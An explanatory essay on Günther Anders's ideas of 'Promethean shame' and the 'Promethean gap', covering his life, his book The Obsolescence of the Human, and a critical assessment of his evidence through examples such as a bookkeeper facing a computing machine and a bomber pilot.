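# Promethean shame and the Promethean gap: Günther Anders on humans and their machines

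## Who Günther Anders was and what he set out to explain

Günther Anders (1902–1992) was a German-Jewish philosopher and anti-nuclear campaigner who spent most of his working life studying what technology does to the people who make it and live with it. His main work, *Die Antiquiertheit des Menschen* (1956), now in English as *The Obsolescence of the Human*, is the source of two ideas named after Prometheus, the Titan who stole fire from the gods. "Promethean shame" is what people feel, according to Anders, when they compare themselves with machines that outdo them. They are ashamed that they were born rather than designed, as machines are, and that their bodies are fixed and mortal. The "Promethean gap" (*prometheisches Gefälle*, also translated "gradient" or "discrepancy") is the distance between what people can produce and what they can imagine, feel and take responsibility for.

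### Life

Anders's father was William Stern, the psychologist still remembered for the intelligence quotient. Stern's *Person und Sache* ("Person and Thing", 1906) defended the idea of the person against a psychology that did without it. Anders (1956) dedicated *Die Antiquiertheit des Menschen* to him and corrected him in the dedication. Stern had believed for years that bad science turned persons into things. Anders wrote that the real cause was how people treat one another, and that Stern came to see this only after the Nazis had driven him out. Still, Anders credited his father with giving him the notion of human dignity, and he judges technology by that notion throughout the book.

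Anders took his doctorate in 1923 under Edmund Husserl, the founder of phenomenology, a philosophy that describes experience as people live it. In 1925 he followed Martin Heidegger to Marburg, where he met Hannah Arendt (Morat 2006). They were married from 1929 to 1937. Around 1930 he began to sign his work "Anders", which means "different". He kept phenomenology's habit of starting with a small scene and asking what must be true of people for them to behave as they do.

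In 1933 he fled to Paris, and in 1936 he moved to the United States, where he lived for fourteen years on odd jobs, working in a factory, in a Hollywood costume store and as a museum guide. On 11 March 1942, in California, he toured a technical exhibition with an acquaintance whom his diary calls T. Whenever one of the complicated machines started up, T. lowered his eyes, fell silent and hid his hands behind his back, as if they were too clumsy to be seen beside the machines. Anders soon began watching T. instead of the exhibits. That day he wrote down a provisional name, "Promethean shame", for shame at the humiliatingly high quality of things that people have made themselves. One observer's account of one man on one morning is a slender basis for the concept, but the first essay of the book opens with that account.

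Hiroshima gave Anders his other theme. Schraube's *Torturing Things* names exile, Auschwitz and Hiroshima as the experiences behind his ideas. *Prometheanism & Human Obsolescence* (Dawsey, 2026) stresses the importance he gave to 1945, the year from which human beings were "the first Titans", able to kill humanity as a whole. The people who built the bomb could not picture what it would do, so it outdid the human mind as the machine at the exhibition had outdone the body. Anders returned to Europe in 1950 and settled in Vienna, where he spent much of his time campaigning against nuclear weapons. This work included a long correspondence with Claude Eatherly, one of the Hiroshima pilots.

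### The book and its translations

*The Obsolescence of the Human* consists of four seemingly unrelated essays. The first is about Promethean shame. The second is about radio and television, which bring the world into the home as pictures, until people mistake the pictures for the world and organisers stage events to suit the broadcast. The third is a short piece on Samuel Beckett's play *Waiting for Godot*, whose characters have nothing to do and go on waiting. In the last, Anders asks why people do not fear the hydrogen bomb as they should, a failure he calls "apocalypse blindness".

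In all of them, Anders asks what technology has made of people before they can make anything of it, rather than what Washington or Moscow makes of it. He thought it an illusion to reply, as people usually do, that a device is only a means and everything depends on how people use it. In his view, each device depends on other devices and creates demand for more, so that together they form a world rather than a set of tools, and nobody chooses a world the way they choose a tool. He knew this would sound reactionary. At a conference where he had described the modern flood of images, a member of the audience called him a "romantic reactionary". When Anders pressed him, the man explained that the romanticism lay in stubbornly insisting on a humane concept of the human being.

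Volume two did not appear until 1980. In it Anders describes the whole work as a philosophical anthropology in the epoch of technocracy, meaning a theory of what human beings are once their world has become technical. He explained the delay in a preface, dated Vienna, October 1979, to the fifth German edition of volume one. The Spanish translation, *La obsolescencia del hombre* (2011), includes the full preface. Anders had thought it improper to write merely academic theory about a threat that hung over more than universities, and he had spent the years between the volumes protesting against the bomb and the Vietnam War. A third volume never came out (Müller and Mellor, 2019, *Utopia Inverted*).

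The same preface has the shortest statement of what Anders thought he had shown. He lists three theses:

- We are no match for the perfection of our products.
- We produce more than we can picture or answer for.
- We believe that what we can do, we may do, or rather should do, or rather must do.

Promethean shame belongs to the first thesis and the Promethean gap to the second. The third has no such name and gets less attention, but it makes the other two more dangerous, because people who feel obliged to use every new ability will not stop to ask whether they can live up to it. Anders insisted that the theses were diagnoses, not forecasts, which means they have to be true of people now.

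By the end of the twentieth century the two volumes had sold about 140,000 copies, mostly to readers outside the universities. Readers of English had only fragments. A version of the television essay appeared in an American anthology in the 1950s, and the website libcom carried English texts of the essay, titled *The World as Phantom and as Matrix*, and of volume two. Christopher John Müller translated the essay on shame for his own book *Prometheanism* (2016). In 2025 the University of Minnesota Press published his translation of volume one, the first authorised English version of the whole volume. Pollman, in *On the Asynchronicity of Günther Anders*, calls it the first full translation. Fuchs (2017), in *Günther Anders' Undiscovered Critical Theory of Technology*, blames the lack of translations for the neglect of Anders in English, though the neglect probably also explains why so little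 was translated. Anders wrote mostly in German, never held a professorship and had no academic patron abroad.

### Prometheus and the unfinished human

In Greek myth, Prometheus defies the Olympian gods by bringing fire to human beings, and Zeus punishes him terribly. European writers from Goethe and Shelley to Sartre admired him as a rebel. Anders examined this hero in his diary on 13 March 1942, two days after the exhibition. He wrote that Promethean defiance had meant refusing to owe anything, even oneself, to others, and that Promethean pride had meant owing everything to oneself alone, which was the attitude of the nineteenth-century self-made man. But in Anders's account Prometheus won too completely, and now he compares himself with his own works and finds himself inferior. The Prometheus of today asks, "Who am I anyway?", and Anders calls him the court dwarf of his own machine park.

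After this reversal, people still want to make themselves, but for a different reason. The old Prometheus could not bear to be the creature of a god or of nature. His successor minds that he is not a product, because he ranks things that are made above things that grow. Anders illustrates this with a legend he invented about a god called Bamba, who created the mountains and then hid forever, ashamed that he was not one of them.

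Bamba comes from Molussia, the imaginary country in Anders's anti-fascist novel *The Molussian Catacomb*, as does an older story about the origin of human beings. Political Theology's *Promethean Speculations* traces this story to a version of the Prometheus myth in which the older gods leave the human being incomplete. Zeus wants to destroy the botched creature, but Prometheus saves it because he sees room for improvement. In Anders's retelling, the Molussian gods finish the world, grow bored with creatures that all follow their purpose, and add one more, kneaded but not baked. It has no task or place and is "superfluous in the world".

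The fable drew on a theory that Anders had worked on since the 1920s, which Bolin (2024) sets out in *Unworldliness*. A plant stays where it is rooted. An animal can stray, but its surroundings contain what it needs and its instincts guide it; a migratory bird does not have to learn its route. Human beings arrive helpless, with weak instincts, and come to know the world only later, through experience. No particular world fits them, so they build one on top of the world they find, and can always build another. Being artificial is therefore their nature. Anders was arguing against his teacher Heidegger, who had defined human existence as "being-in-the-world". Anders replied that people begin as strangers in the world.

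How much shame this early theory contains depends partly on how one reads it. *Promethean Speculations* finds resentment in it: the creature without a place wants to "take revenge on the world" by making everything in it depend on human purposes. Bolin finds shame, which arises when a person who would like to be his own author encounters something in himself that he neither created nor controls. The two readings are probably compatible, since both start from the fact that people do not choose their origins. Resentment drives people to produce things, and once those products are good enough to envy, people already embarrassed by their origins can compare themselves with what they have made.

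Anders's early essays are hard to reconcile with his position in 1956. In the essays, humans suffer from having no fixed nature, but by 1956 they suffer because their nature is too fixed, with a body hardly different from a cave dweller's. Anders does not discuss this change in his introduction, but he partly resolves it by comparing history to a stage production. People are almost free when they build the sets and props, but they reach their limits much sooner when they have to change themselves, as actors, to suit the new set. On this view, human freedom was uneven from the start, and the Promethean gap is the form this unevenness takes once production speeds up.

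### Exaggeration as a method

Anders called his method "occasional philosophy", a cross between metaphysics and journalism. It starts with something disturbing in the present, such as a television set or a computing machine, and jumps abruptly to basic questions about human beings. He did not care whether this counted as philosophy, and wrote that it makes little difference whether people call tomatoes fruit or vegetables, so long as they are nourishing.

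He also warned readers that some of his descriptions would sound exaggerated because they were. He defended this by comparing exaggeration to the microscope and the telescope, which enlarge things the naked eye would miss. The changes machines cause in people are similarly hard to see. People change much more slowly than machines, so many of the new traits are only half formed. Others never take shape and appear only in panic or breakdown. His example is an American bomber pilot who had helped destroy cities without thinking about it. After the war the man tried to take in what he had done, failed, and fled into a monastery. A year later the newspapers quoted him as saying, "I still don't get it".

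An accurate description of people in this state would show nothing definite, so Anders describes them as if they had already completed the change they seem to be undergoing. He adds that exaggeration is also a feature of the age itself, since the change is forced by drastic means such as "human engineering", the reshaping of bodies and habits to meet the demands of machines.

This is a good reason to look hard for faint signs, but the comparison with the microscope makes the method seem more reliable than it is. Anyone who distrusts a microscope can look up its magnification or try another instrument. Anders gives no scale, so a reader cannot tell how much he has enlarged T.'s embarrassment, or what observation would show that the line runs in some other direction. According to Political Theology's *Günther Anders as Prophet*, academic philosophers in 1956 dismissed the book as imprecise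 and insufficiently philosophical. That essay defends him as a kind of prophet whose intuition grasps what analysis misses. This defence concedes more than Anders did, because he held that exaggeration was the only way to knowledge of such things, and readers can reasonably ask for evidence of what he claimed to know.

### What divides his readers

The oldest doubt about Promethean shame is whether it exists. When Anders read his diary entries aloud, one listener objected that they had never been able to observe such shame. Anders answered that shame is hidden by nature and has to be inferred from behaviour. This may well be right, but it makes his claim about as hard to refute as to confirm.

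Anders takes conflicting positions on whether people can close the gap. His 1956 introduction treats imagination and feeling as capacities that nobody can stretch at will, but his essay on the bomb has a chapter on training the moral imagination, the ability to picture and feel what one's actions bring about. In the 1979 preface, he took back part of his verdict on television. He wrote that pictures of the Vietnam War had shaken millions of Americans into protest, and that pictures were at least better than nothing. If he was right, people's feelings can sometimes catch up with what they do, given the right help.

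The dispute about causes is more political. Anders thought his subject cut across classes, and that it would be absurd to distinguish a middle-class atom bomb problem from a proletarian one. Dawsey, who writes for a socialist readership, objects that this view blames mechanisation and overlooks competition, profit and the people who decide what gets built. Which of them is right affects what people should do, because training might address a flaw in the human make-up, but a problem of ownership calls for political action.

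More recent readers have applied both ideas to artificial intelligence. *Günther Anders as Prophet* holds that people now measure their own thinking against language models and find it frail. In the journal issue that Müller and Mellor edited, Elke Schwarz argues that people must exercise their moral imagination to keep their capacity for responsibility from withering as AI spreads. These are interpretations, and neither measures how people behave. Someone who follows a machine's advice may feel small beside it, or may simply have noticed that it is usually right. Promethean shame helps explain that person's behavior only if it has an effect that the machine's track record does not account for.

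## Promethean shame: the case that people feel inferior to what they make

Anders's essay "On Promethean Shame" fills more than seventy pages of the 1956 volume, and he spends much of that space showing that he means "shame" literally. He thinks people standing before their own products feel what their ancestors felt before persons of authority, including the wish not to be seen.

Suppose an office buys a computing machine in the mid-1950s, and a bookkeeper who has added columns of figures for fifteen years watches it finish a week of her work before lunch.

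### Born, not made

Anders first wrote in his diary that T., his companion at the exhibition, had behaved "as if" he were ashamed, but then decided that "as if" was too timid. T. said nothing more until long after they had left, and Anders took this silence as confirmation that he was ashamed. He reasoned that ashamed people hide, so a man who chatted about his embarrassment would not have been ashamed.

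Anders traced the shame that made T. hide his hands to T.'s birth, which no engineer had calculated. Snobs used to look down on people of low birth, but on Anders's account, T. thought his own birth was low simply because it was a birth. Because he rejected his origin, he also rejected himself as its result.

Anders compares this to an error that Augustine describes in the *Confessions*, the worship of a created thing in place of its creator. T. likewise ranks machines above their makers. But for Augustine the honour is due to God, while here it is due to the human beings who built the machines. So rather than being proud, T. denies his own kind the credit it has earned, which Anders calls self-degradation.

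The bookkeeper, then, would have to feel that the machine adds well because it was designed to add, unlike her own head, which nobody designed. Few people would say this. Anders does not need them to, since T. never said it either, but his case therefore depends entirely on how well he can read behaviour.

### Why pride does not come naturally

When Anders read from the diary, one listener called the idea absurd, saying that we made the machines, so the natural attitude towards them is pride. Anders asked who "we" were. A small minority of scientists, inventors and experts really understand the devices and may talk that way. The other 99 per cent, by his rough count, did not make them. Factory workers helped, but industry splits production into so many small operations that no worker can find a trace of his own skill in the finished article, and Anders held that people can be proud only of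 work that bears such a trace.

Everyone else sees the product in a shop, as something they can or cannot afford. Such goods are more likely "proof of one's own insufficiency than evidence of one's power", in the English wording that Desperado Philosophy's *Promethean Shame* takes from the writer Nicholas Carr. Anders adds that a shopping street is a permanent exhibition of what one does not have.

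Anders's best evidence is the pronoun people use when they admire a machine. He imagines a man seeing a working computing machine for the first time. The man shakes his head and murmurs about what "it" can do. Anders says only an invented clown would exclaim how great "we" are to have managed this. The man feels ill at ease in his own skin, because "the machine half gives him the creeps and half puts him to shame". Carr thinks this sentence describes very well how people now respond to generative AI.

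The bookkeeper fits the description. If a colleague tells her that the machine is a triumph of the human mind, she can agree and feel no better, because someone else invented it.

This answers the listener convincingly, but it proves less than Anders wants. People are often proud of things they had no part in, such as a football team's victory, so he is too strict in requiring a personal trace. A spectator could be proud on behalf of the species. Anders has shown that pride is not automatic, but people who don't feel it could just as well be indifferent as ashamed.

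### Taking the machine's side

Another listener thought that T. merely illustrated "reification", the social critics' word for turning people into things. Anders replied that a person who suffers from reification minds being treated as a thing, whereas T. minded not being one. He had "deserted" to the camp of the devices and despised himself as they would have if they could. At first a person in this position only judges that things are superior, but later the judgment becomes second nature and he feels it.

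The case for Promethean shame depends on people having already accepted the machine's strengths as the standard for themselves. A bookkeeper is not ashamed of being slower than a lorry. Being slower than a machine at addition can shame her only if she has come to believe that a good mind consists of speed and accuracy.

Anders uses make-up to show that people do accept it. He writes that young women think their fingernails fit for the office only when the nails have the same dead polish as the tools they handle. For them, "naked" now means unprocessed rather than unclothed. Ursitti (2021), in *Promethean Shame as the Hidden Instrumentum Redemptionis Humanae*, objects that make-up is an ancient practice. The objection is fair but does not quite refute the example, because people could have painted themselves for thousands of years and only recently begun trying to look manufactured. Anders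 would need evidence of that aim, however, and he offers only the shine on the nails.

### Shame as a failure to identify with oneself

Anders defines shame as a failed attempt to identify with oneself. His example is a man with a hunched back. The hump seems to the man to be something he has rather than something he is, but he cannot take off his body like a coat, so he is forced to say both "this is me" and "this is not me". Because he can never settle this contradiction, the shame keeps starting again, even when he thought he was already well into it. Anders expressly distinguishes this restless state from a settled mood, although Grigenti (2016), in *Günther Anders*, calls Promethean shame a mood.

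Anders argues that a man with a hump is ashamed of it because he cannot help having it. A moralist would tell him that this is a reason not to be ashamed, but the man has told himself the same thing all his life. In Anders's account, people want to be entirely free and entirely themselves, but they find that they never chose their body, sex or birth. He calls such things the "ontic dowry", meaning what a person brings along merely by existing. He explains guilt in the same way, saying that a wrongdoer is ashamed less of the deed than of being the one who did it.

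The bookkeeper's dowry includes a head that tires and makes mistakes. She did not choose it, but she cannot pass it off as someone else's. If she measures herself by the machine, she has to see her head both as a defect and as herself. That would be shame in Anders's sense, even though she has done nothing wrong.

Anders then noticed that his definition left out a very common case. A stranger asks a small child its name, and the child hides in its mother's skirts. The definition doesn't cover this shame because the child is not struggling against its dowry. The child has been living as part of the family without being singled out, and the question forces it to act as a separate person before it feels like one. It is ashamed of being an "I" at all. Anders came to think that this kind of shame was older and more general. People also feel it when they face a crowd to speak or wear the wrong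 clothes.

#### Why people hide it

A person who is ashamed wants to disappear but cannot. His embarrassment draws attention to the flaw he wants to conceal, so he becomes ashamed of being ashamed, and the feeling grows. Anders argues that the person tries to stop this by hiding his wish to hide. He acts casual, or even brazen, like someone in a torn dress who carries on as confidently as if it were whole. Promethean shame is even harder to see, because it arises between a person and a thing, and usually nobody else is there to notice.

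#### Whether it needs an onlooker

The most radical objection Anders faced was that "shame" could only be a metaphor here, because real shame is felt before someone who watches and judges, and machines have no eyes. Anders agreed that all shame is felt before some authority, a relation he calls *coram*, Latin for "in the presence of". But he denied that the authority must be able to see.

Anders argues that when people are not theorising, they feel that the world looks back at them. Readers understand at once when a poet writes that a mountain peak stares down threateningly, and even Robinson Crusoe, alone on his island, did not go about naked. Anders suggests trying to think, in earnest, that the chair you sit on every day has never seen you, that your mirror does not know you, and that the picture over your bed hangs in eternal night. He says the thought is so strange that one seems to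 breathe the air of another planet. He concludes that people feel seen by a thing because they are already ashamed before it as their superior, whereas the objection assumes that they must first establish that it can see them.

Political Theology's *On the Soul and Its Discontents* argues that the real novelty of Promethean shame is that a person can feel it with no human or god watching. The experiment makes it believable that people sometimes feel watched by things, but it does not show that the things are doing the judging. Suppose the bookkeeper comes in alone on a Saturday, checks an old column on the machine, finds her own mistake and blushes. The machine may be her judge, but she may just as well be imagining her employer, since people who blush alone usually have somebody in mind.

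### The body as a faulty construction

Anders says a list of human defects would be as long as the list of all the virtues of all possible machines, and he picks two. One is that the human body is fixed. An American air force instructor told his cadets that, measured against his tasks, the human being was a "faulty construction". Anders does not care whether the man was joking. Nobody constructed human beings, so only someone who already sees them as devices can find the construction faulty.

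The instructor thought of the human being as a part to be fitted into existing equipment. His complaint was that the part does not fit, rather than the familiar one that people are weaker or slower than machines. He would say that things are adaptable and people are rigid, the reverse of the usual comforting view, because engineers constantly rebuild their devices while the pilot brings the same body to each new aircraft. Freedom has passed from people to things. Anders writes that when Icarus falls today, it is because Icarus himself has failed, not the wax on his wings. The human being has become "the saboteur of his own achievements".

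Anders describes how people respond with human engineering. If pilots must endure extreme cold, thin air or violent rotation, engineers build a cold chamber, a low-pressure chamber or a centrifuge. The experimenters find the limit of what a body can barely endure and train the subject until he is used to it. Then they move the limit a little further and begin again. They are looking for the points where the body still gives way, and have no interest in what it is like by nature.

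Anders sees these trials as the initiation rites of the robot age. In such rites young people suffer pain to join the adults, and here the machines count as the adults. He also sees a reversal of supply and demand. Advertisers may invent our needs, but we are still the ones who have them, whereas in the centrifuge the equipment has the need and the person tries to meet it. Educators once taught that people had a duty to develop a child's gifts. Anders says people now feel that duty towards devices and think it wrong to stop one from becoming all it could be, even the hydrogen bomb.

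Anders condemned altering the human body for the sake of machines, with machines as the model. He called this attitude "hubristic humility" because remaking a human being is enormously presumptuous, yet these people do it to make themselves smaller. He did not object to altering the body as such, and he denied being a "metaphysical conservative" who thinks whatever exists is good, which matters for later disputes about transhumanism.

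The bookkeeper has a milder version of the same experience. The new machine accepts figures only in a certain form, so the firm sends her on a course, where she learns to write her sevens differently and to work in batches. A year later the firm buys another model and sends her on another course.

All this shows people adapting themselves to equipment, but not that they are ashamed. A pilot has good reason to sit in a centrifuge, since the training helps him avoid fainting at the controls, and the bookkeeper wants to keep her job. Anders could rightly reply that usefulness does not explain the contempt in "faulty construction". But we cannot infer what the cadets felt from a single phrase that an instructor used, possibly as a joke.

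### One copy only

The other defect is that people perish and nobody can replace them. Products also wear out, often by design. But when a light bulb burns out, its owner screws in another of the same model, and Anders asks whether the new bulb has in effect become the old one. He calls this "industrial reincarnation", because a mass-produced article continues to exist through its series for as long as the model exists.

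Anders illustrates this shame with the Nazi book burning of 1933. The fire at the library of Alexandria destroyed its books for good. Thousands of pages burned in 1933, yet in a sense none did, because each had hundreds or thousands of identical copies elsewhere. Anders pictures the models of the books dancing unseen around the pyre and mocking the crowd. Human beings have no such copies. In the world of branded goods, existing only once looks like a disadvantage, and Anders calls the resulting distress the "malaise of uniqueness".

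Anders grants that modern people are already replaceable from an employer's point of view. If a bookkeeper dies, the firm will hire another by the end of the month. But when the new bookkeeper says "I", she means a different person, and the old one has not survived in her. Humanists have always praised people as irreplaceable, but in the malaise of uniqueness people feel this as a flaw.

Anders supports this with a visit to a dying man in a Californian hospital. The patient said that there was not much to any of us. He asked whether the doctors could preserve him like fruit, and said that they had no "spare men" either, although there were spares for everything else. His last words to Anders were "Isn't it a shame?" Anders tells this story to prove that the emotion is real shame and not a metaphor, and he relies most on that last sentence. But in ordinary English "isn't it a shame?" means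 "isn't it a pity?", so the man was probably expressing regret, and Anders may have taken an idiom literally.

Anders's second kind of evidence is the craze for pictures, which he calls "iconomania". People cannot be mass-produced, so they make copies of themselves in photographs. They worship film stars because stars have done this most successfully. A famous actress exists in thousands of copies, like a nail varnish, and people can still see her smile after she is dead. Photographs are still only a substitute for mass production, because a photograph of a person is not another person, whereas the next light bulb is a real light bulb.

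Here Anders is more careful than his reputation suggests. He says that iconomania has several causes, and he calls it at least a "philosophical exaggeration" to say that everybody positively wants to exist in multiple copies. In his view, people want to be rid of their uniqueness in the way they want not to die, without being able to picture the alternative. Even so, some of his evidence can also be read against him. He remarks that people carry pictures of their families as well as of themselves, but someone who keeps a child's photograph in her purse is not trying to multiply the child, and probably carries it because there is only one.

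### Jazz and the conveyor belt

Anders thought that people acted out their wish to merge with their machines when they danced to jazz. Many of his contemporaries dismissed this music in racial terms, as an echo of the jungle. He replied that it was at least equally "machine music", in which a beat like that of a stamping press cuts the sliding melody into equal pieces. In his account, the dancers work as transformers, converting animal energy, much of it sexual, into mechanical motion. Their faces go blank or glassy, because a face marks a particular person and has no function in a machine. He imagined a new "face-shame", in which a dancer is embarrassed to have a face at all.

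For this reason Anders considered jazz too serious for the concert hall. When a Viennese audience rioted at a concert performance, he thought they had every reason to, because he saw them as members of a cult who had come to take part but had to sit and listen. This is the essay's least reliable chapter, since Anders quotes no dancer, and a dancer's blank face may only show concentration on the steps. But his conclusion is modest. If people became one with their machines at work, they would not need a ritual to achieve it at night, so the ritual suggests that they usually fail.

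Anders looks for proof of the failure in conveyor-belt work. He had worked in a factory himself, and he describes well what it is like to learn such a job. The beginner has to concentrate as hard as possible on working without effort, watch himself closely to become automatic, and pull himself together so as not to act as himself. Violinists and carpenters also adapt to their instruments and tools, but the worker on the belt has to turn his own action into a process whose pace somebody else has set.

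Once the worker succeeds, he stops noticing himself. Then the belt runs a little too fast, his mind wanders, or his nose itches. He falls behind and encounters himself again, as the one component that has failed. In Anders's words, which Ursitti quotes in English, "This encounter only occurs because there is an interference." The worker discovers his self as the disturbance, rather than first finding it by looking inward. He no longer distinguishes between his mind and his body, because measured against the machine both belong to what is left over.

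So the worker feels the same shame as the shy child. He had been comfortably part of something larger, and his slip exposes him as an "I". Political Theology illustrates the essay with Charlie Chaplin's factory worker in *Modern Times*, who cannot keep up with the line and falls into the machine. His failure to keep up fits Anders's account, but Anders mentions the film to disagree with it. Chaplin's hero is horrified to find that he twitches like a machine even after he has stopped work. Anders says that this man does not exist, and that the modern worker is appalled to find how much of him is still not a machine.

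In an office that has arranged its day around the computer, the bookkeeper feeds it figures for hours and is hardly aware of herself. Then she transposes two digits and the machine stops. If Anders is right, she feels at that moment that she is the only thing in the office that could have made that mistake.

### Shame, envy, awe or fatigue

The conveyor belt is Anders's strongest example because most people will recognise the experience, but it is hard to say what that experience is. A worker who falls behind may be tired or afraid, and Anders writes of the fear of not keeping pace. He may also feel ordinary shame because his foreman is watching and the next man on the line has to wait for him. The scene can be explained without assuming that he feels ashamed before the machine.

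T. presents the same problem. He lowered his eyes and fell silent, but visitors to a cathedral do the same, and we call it awe. Hands behind the back look more like shame, but people often walk through exhibitions that way, if only because they are not supposed to touch anything. There was also a human onlooker, Anders himself, and T. may have gone quiet because he noticed Anders watching him. The patient in California seems to have envied the peaches their shelf life, and he was afraid of dying. Anders's one public example is General MacArthur, who lost a wartime decision to an "electric brain" and was humiliated before the whole world.

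Anders's own definition does let us tell the feelings apart, at least in principle. If the bookkeeper envies the machine, she wants its speed for herself or would enjoy seeing it break down. If she is in awe of it, she forgets herself and brings her sister to see it. If she is tired, a long column of figures would trouble her just as much with no computer in the building, and the feeling would pass after a holiday. If she is ashamed, she will avoid doing sums where anyone could compare the results, perhaps even when she is alone. Above all, hearing that nobody expects a human being to keep up with a computer will not help her. That should comfort an anxious person, but on Anders's theory it only repeats what she is ashamed of, that she cannot help being slower.

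The feelings are probably mixed. Anders's spectator at the computing machine is half ashamed and half frightened. Müller, introducing the essay in *Prometheanism*, describes its subject more broadly as "feelings of curtailment, obsolescence and solitude" that people have while they use machines. This mixture is easier to believe in than a single new emotion, but it leaves out much of Anders's claim, because someone who merely feels obsolete need not want to hide or to be a machine.

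### When denial counts as evidence

Anders answered the listener who had never observed any such shame by saying that ashamed people conceal it. This is a sound remark about shame in general, and he did not invent it to rescue this theory. But it lets him fit any reaction of the bookkeeper's to the theory. If she blushes at the machine, she is ashamed. If she shows nothing, she is hiding her shame. If she laughs and calls the computer an expensive adding machine, she has moved on to brazenness, which Anders lists among the disguises. Since no behaviour of hers could count against the theory as he states it, her behaviour can't be evidence for it either.

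A claim about hidden feelings is defensible if something other than the denial supports it. We can tell that the woman in the torn dress is covering something up because we can see the tear. The same reasoning applies to the Italian futurist Filippo Tommaso Marinetti, who boasted in 1911 of the coming fusion of man and motor. Toscano, in *The Promethean Gap*, follows the art historian Christine Poggi in reading such boasts as over-compensation by a man frightened by the industrial city. Their evidence includes an essay of 1901, in which Marinetti complained that Milan had no horizon and no sky, and that under the tramway wires one felt caught in a great net. Without this earlier admission of distress, they would be treating a denial as a confession.

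Anders needs evidence of that kind, such as something the bookkeeper told a friend years earlier, or a difference between how she acts in company and how she acts when she believes she is alone. He could have collected some from T., an acquaintance who started talking again once the exhibition was well behind them, but he does not report ever asking T. what he had felt. According to the encyclopedia entry *Günther Anders*, Anders later expressed doubts about whether this kind of shame exists.

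## The Promethean gap: the case that making outruns imagining and feeling

Anders used the Promethean gap to explain a missing feeling, whereas Promethean shame was a feeling he thought people had but denied. People in 1956 knew that a hydrogen bomb could destroy a city and that a war with such bombs might end human history, yet they carried on calmly as usual. Anders thought they were calm because the human ability to make things had outrun the ability to imagine and feel their effects. This idea occupied him for the rest of his life. *Publishing Words to Prevent Them from Becoming True* (Costello, 2014) reports his remark that practically all his writings were variations on it.

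Accounts differ on how quickly Anders arrived at the idea. Schraube (2005), in *Torturing things until they confess*, dates the basic idea to the day after Hiroshima. In a 1982 recollection reproduced on the website Aphelis, Anders says the news left him in a stupor for years. When he finally managed to write about it, in 1952 or 1953, he produced little more than a confession that he could not picture what "we" had made. A few days later he saw that this inability was the reason Hiroshima would probably happen again.

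### Four gaps

In his introduction Anders says that the Promethean gap grows wider every day. He divides it into several gaps, and lists four:

- Making and imagining: we can make the hydrogen bomb, but we cannot adequately picture what it would do.
- Doing and feeling: we can bomb hundreds of thousands of people, but we cannot mourn them or feel remorse.
- Knowledge and conscience: the introduction has no example, but the essay on the bomb supplies one. A man may know that his factory makes poison gas and still regard his own work there as morally clean.
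- The device and the human body: this is the gap behind the air force instructor's remark about a "faulty construction".

In each case, one ability has run ahead and another follows too slowly. Anders says the last gap matters "above all", and he pictures the body as the final straggler in a procession, still dressed in its folk costume. On this view, a person is a loose column of beings of different ages, marching at different speeds. Anders adds further gaps as he needs them, such as the one between knowing a fact and grasping it.

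Anders considered it quite possible that products change too fast and that we have already built a world we are unable to keep up with. So he did not urge people to hurry, though he thought most of them take the pace of production as the standard and blame themselves for falling behind. Instead, he wanted philosophers to find out where our limits lie. Kant had traced the limits of reason, and Anders called for what Pollman quotes in English as a "critique of the limits of all human faculties".

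### What each faculty can hold

"Faculty" is an old philosophical word for a power of the mind. Anders names making, thinking, imagining, feeling and taking responsibility as faculties, and claims that they differ in two ways.

One difference between these faculties is their capacity. A government can plan and carry out the destruction of a large city. Anyone who tries to picture the result gets a blurred image of smoke, blood and rubble, and can feel or answer for far less than that. Anders says that a faculty pushed beyond its limit stops working or no longer registers an increase.

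The other is elasticity. People can expand what they make and think as far as they like, but they can stretch their imagination much less, and their feelings seem almost rigid. One reason, according to Schraube, is that producers can build on what others have already made, whereas nobody can start mourning where an earlier generation left off. Anders thinks historians have written about deeds and ideas but never produced a history of feelings because feelings changed so slowly that people took them for part of nature.

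Anders groups thinking with making, as a capacity that grows. Aphelis compares him with Hannah Arendt, who feared in *The Human Condition* (1958) that we might become unable to think about the things we can do. For Anders, by contrast, a physicist can think about the bomb and calculate its blast correctly, and fails only when he tries to picture or feel what his figures mean.

Anders grants that the Promethean gap is related to the familiar difference between abstract thought, which covers many cases, and perception, which takes in one thing at a time, but he denies that they are the same. Destroying a city is a deed, not an abstraction, and picturing the destroyed city is not perceiving it. He is right, but people destroy cities with the help of maps, tables and target numbers, so abstraction is probably a large part of how our capacity to destroy got so far ahead of our capacity to imagine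 the results.

Anders did not consider unequal faculties a defect in themselves, and thought it might even be a biological disadvantage if people could feel as much as they can do. The trouble starts when the difference becomes so great that a person's faculties no longer deal with the same object. His example is a bomber pilot who, when an interviewer asked what he had been thinking about on his flight, said he couldn't get the 175 dollars he still owed on his refrigerator out of his head. Anders did not care whether the man was cynical or naive. But people often think about bills while doing something dangerous, and we cannot tell from the pilot's answer what he was able to feel afterwards.

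Still, the story shows the kind of failure Anders had in mind. The pilot feels none of the conflict suffered by someone who is aware of both duty and inclination and torn between them. Anders found this peace more frightening than any inner struggle, because a person who feels no strain has no reason to stop.

### Thousands, ten, one

Anders summarized the theory in a series of falling numbers, which he gave more than once with different figures. In the best-known version, we can murder thousands, picture perhaps ten dead, and mourn or repent one at most. Anders presents this as a quotation from his own introduction, but the matching sentence there refers to bombing hundreds of thousands and has no number for the dead we can picture. Two pages after the best-known version, he writes that we can easily kill tens of thousands and can just about picture ten dead, but cannot repent ten. In *Commandments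 in the Atomic Age*, Anders (1957) gives the series in ascending order, writing that we can repent the murder of one man at best and perhaps imagine ten, but can destroy a hundred thousand without difficulty.

The top figure varies a hundredfold, while the lower ones hardly change. That fits the theory, since the number of people we can kill depends on the weapon, but our capacity to mourn them doesn't. However, Anders didn't measure any of these figures, and "ten" and "one" are his impression of himself and the people around him.

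Anders applies the same progression to fear. We can fear our own death, but sharing the mortal fear of ten other people is already too much, and at the thought of the apocalypse the soul stops responding. In a letter to the Hiroshima pilot Claude Eatherly, he asked, "How should one repent 200,000?" Compact's *Günther Anders, the Philosopher at the End of the World* connects this question with the remark attributed to Stalin that one death is a tragedy and a million a statistic.

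The series can mean two things, however. Feeling may have a ceiling, so that victims after the first add nothing, as Anders implies when he says a faculty stops registering increases. A man who has killed a thousand people would then feel as bad as a man who has killed one. A few pages later Anders makes a stronger claim, that our inhibitions, fears and remorse shrink as our deeds grow, which would mean that the man who has killed a thousand feels less bad than the man who has killed one. Anders does not choose between them, although an experiment could distinguish the two claims.

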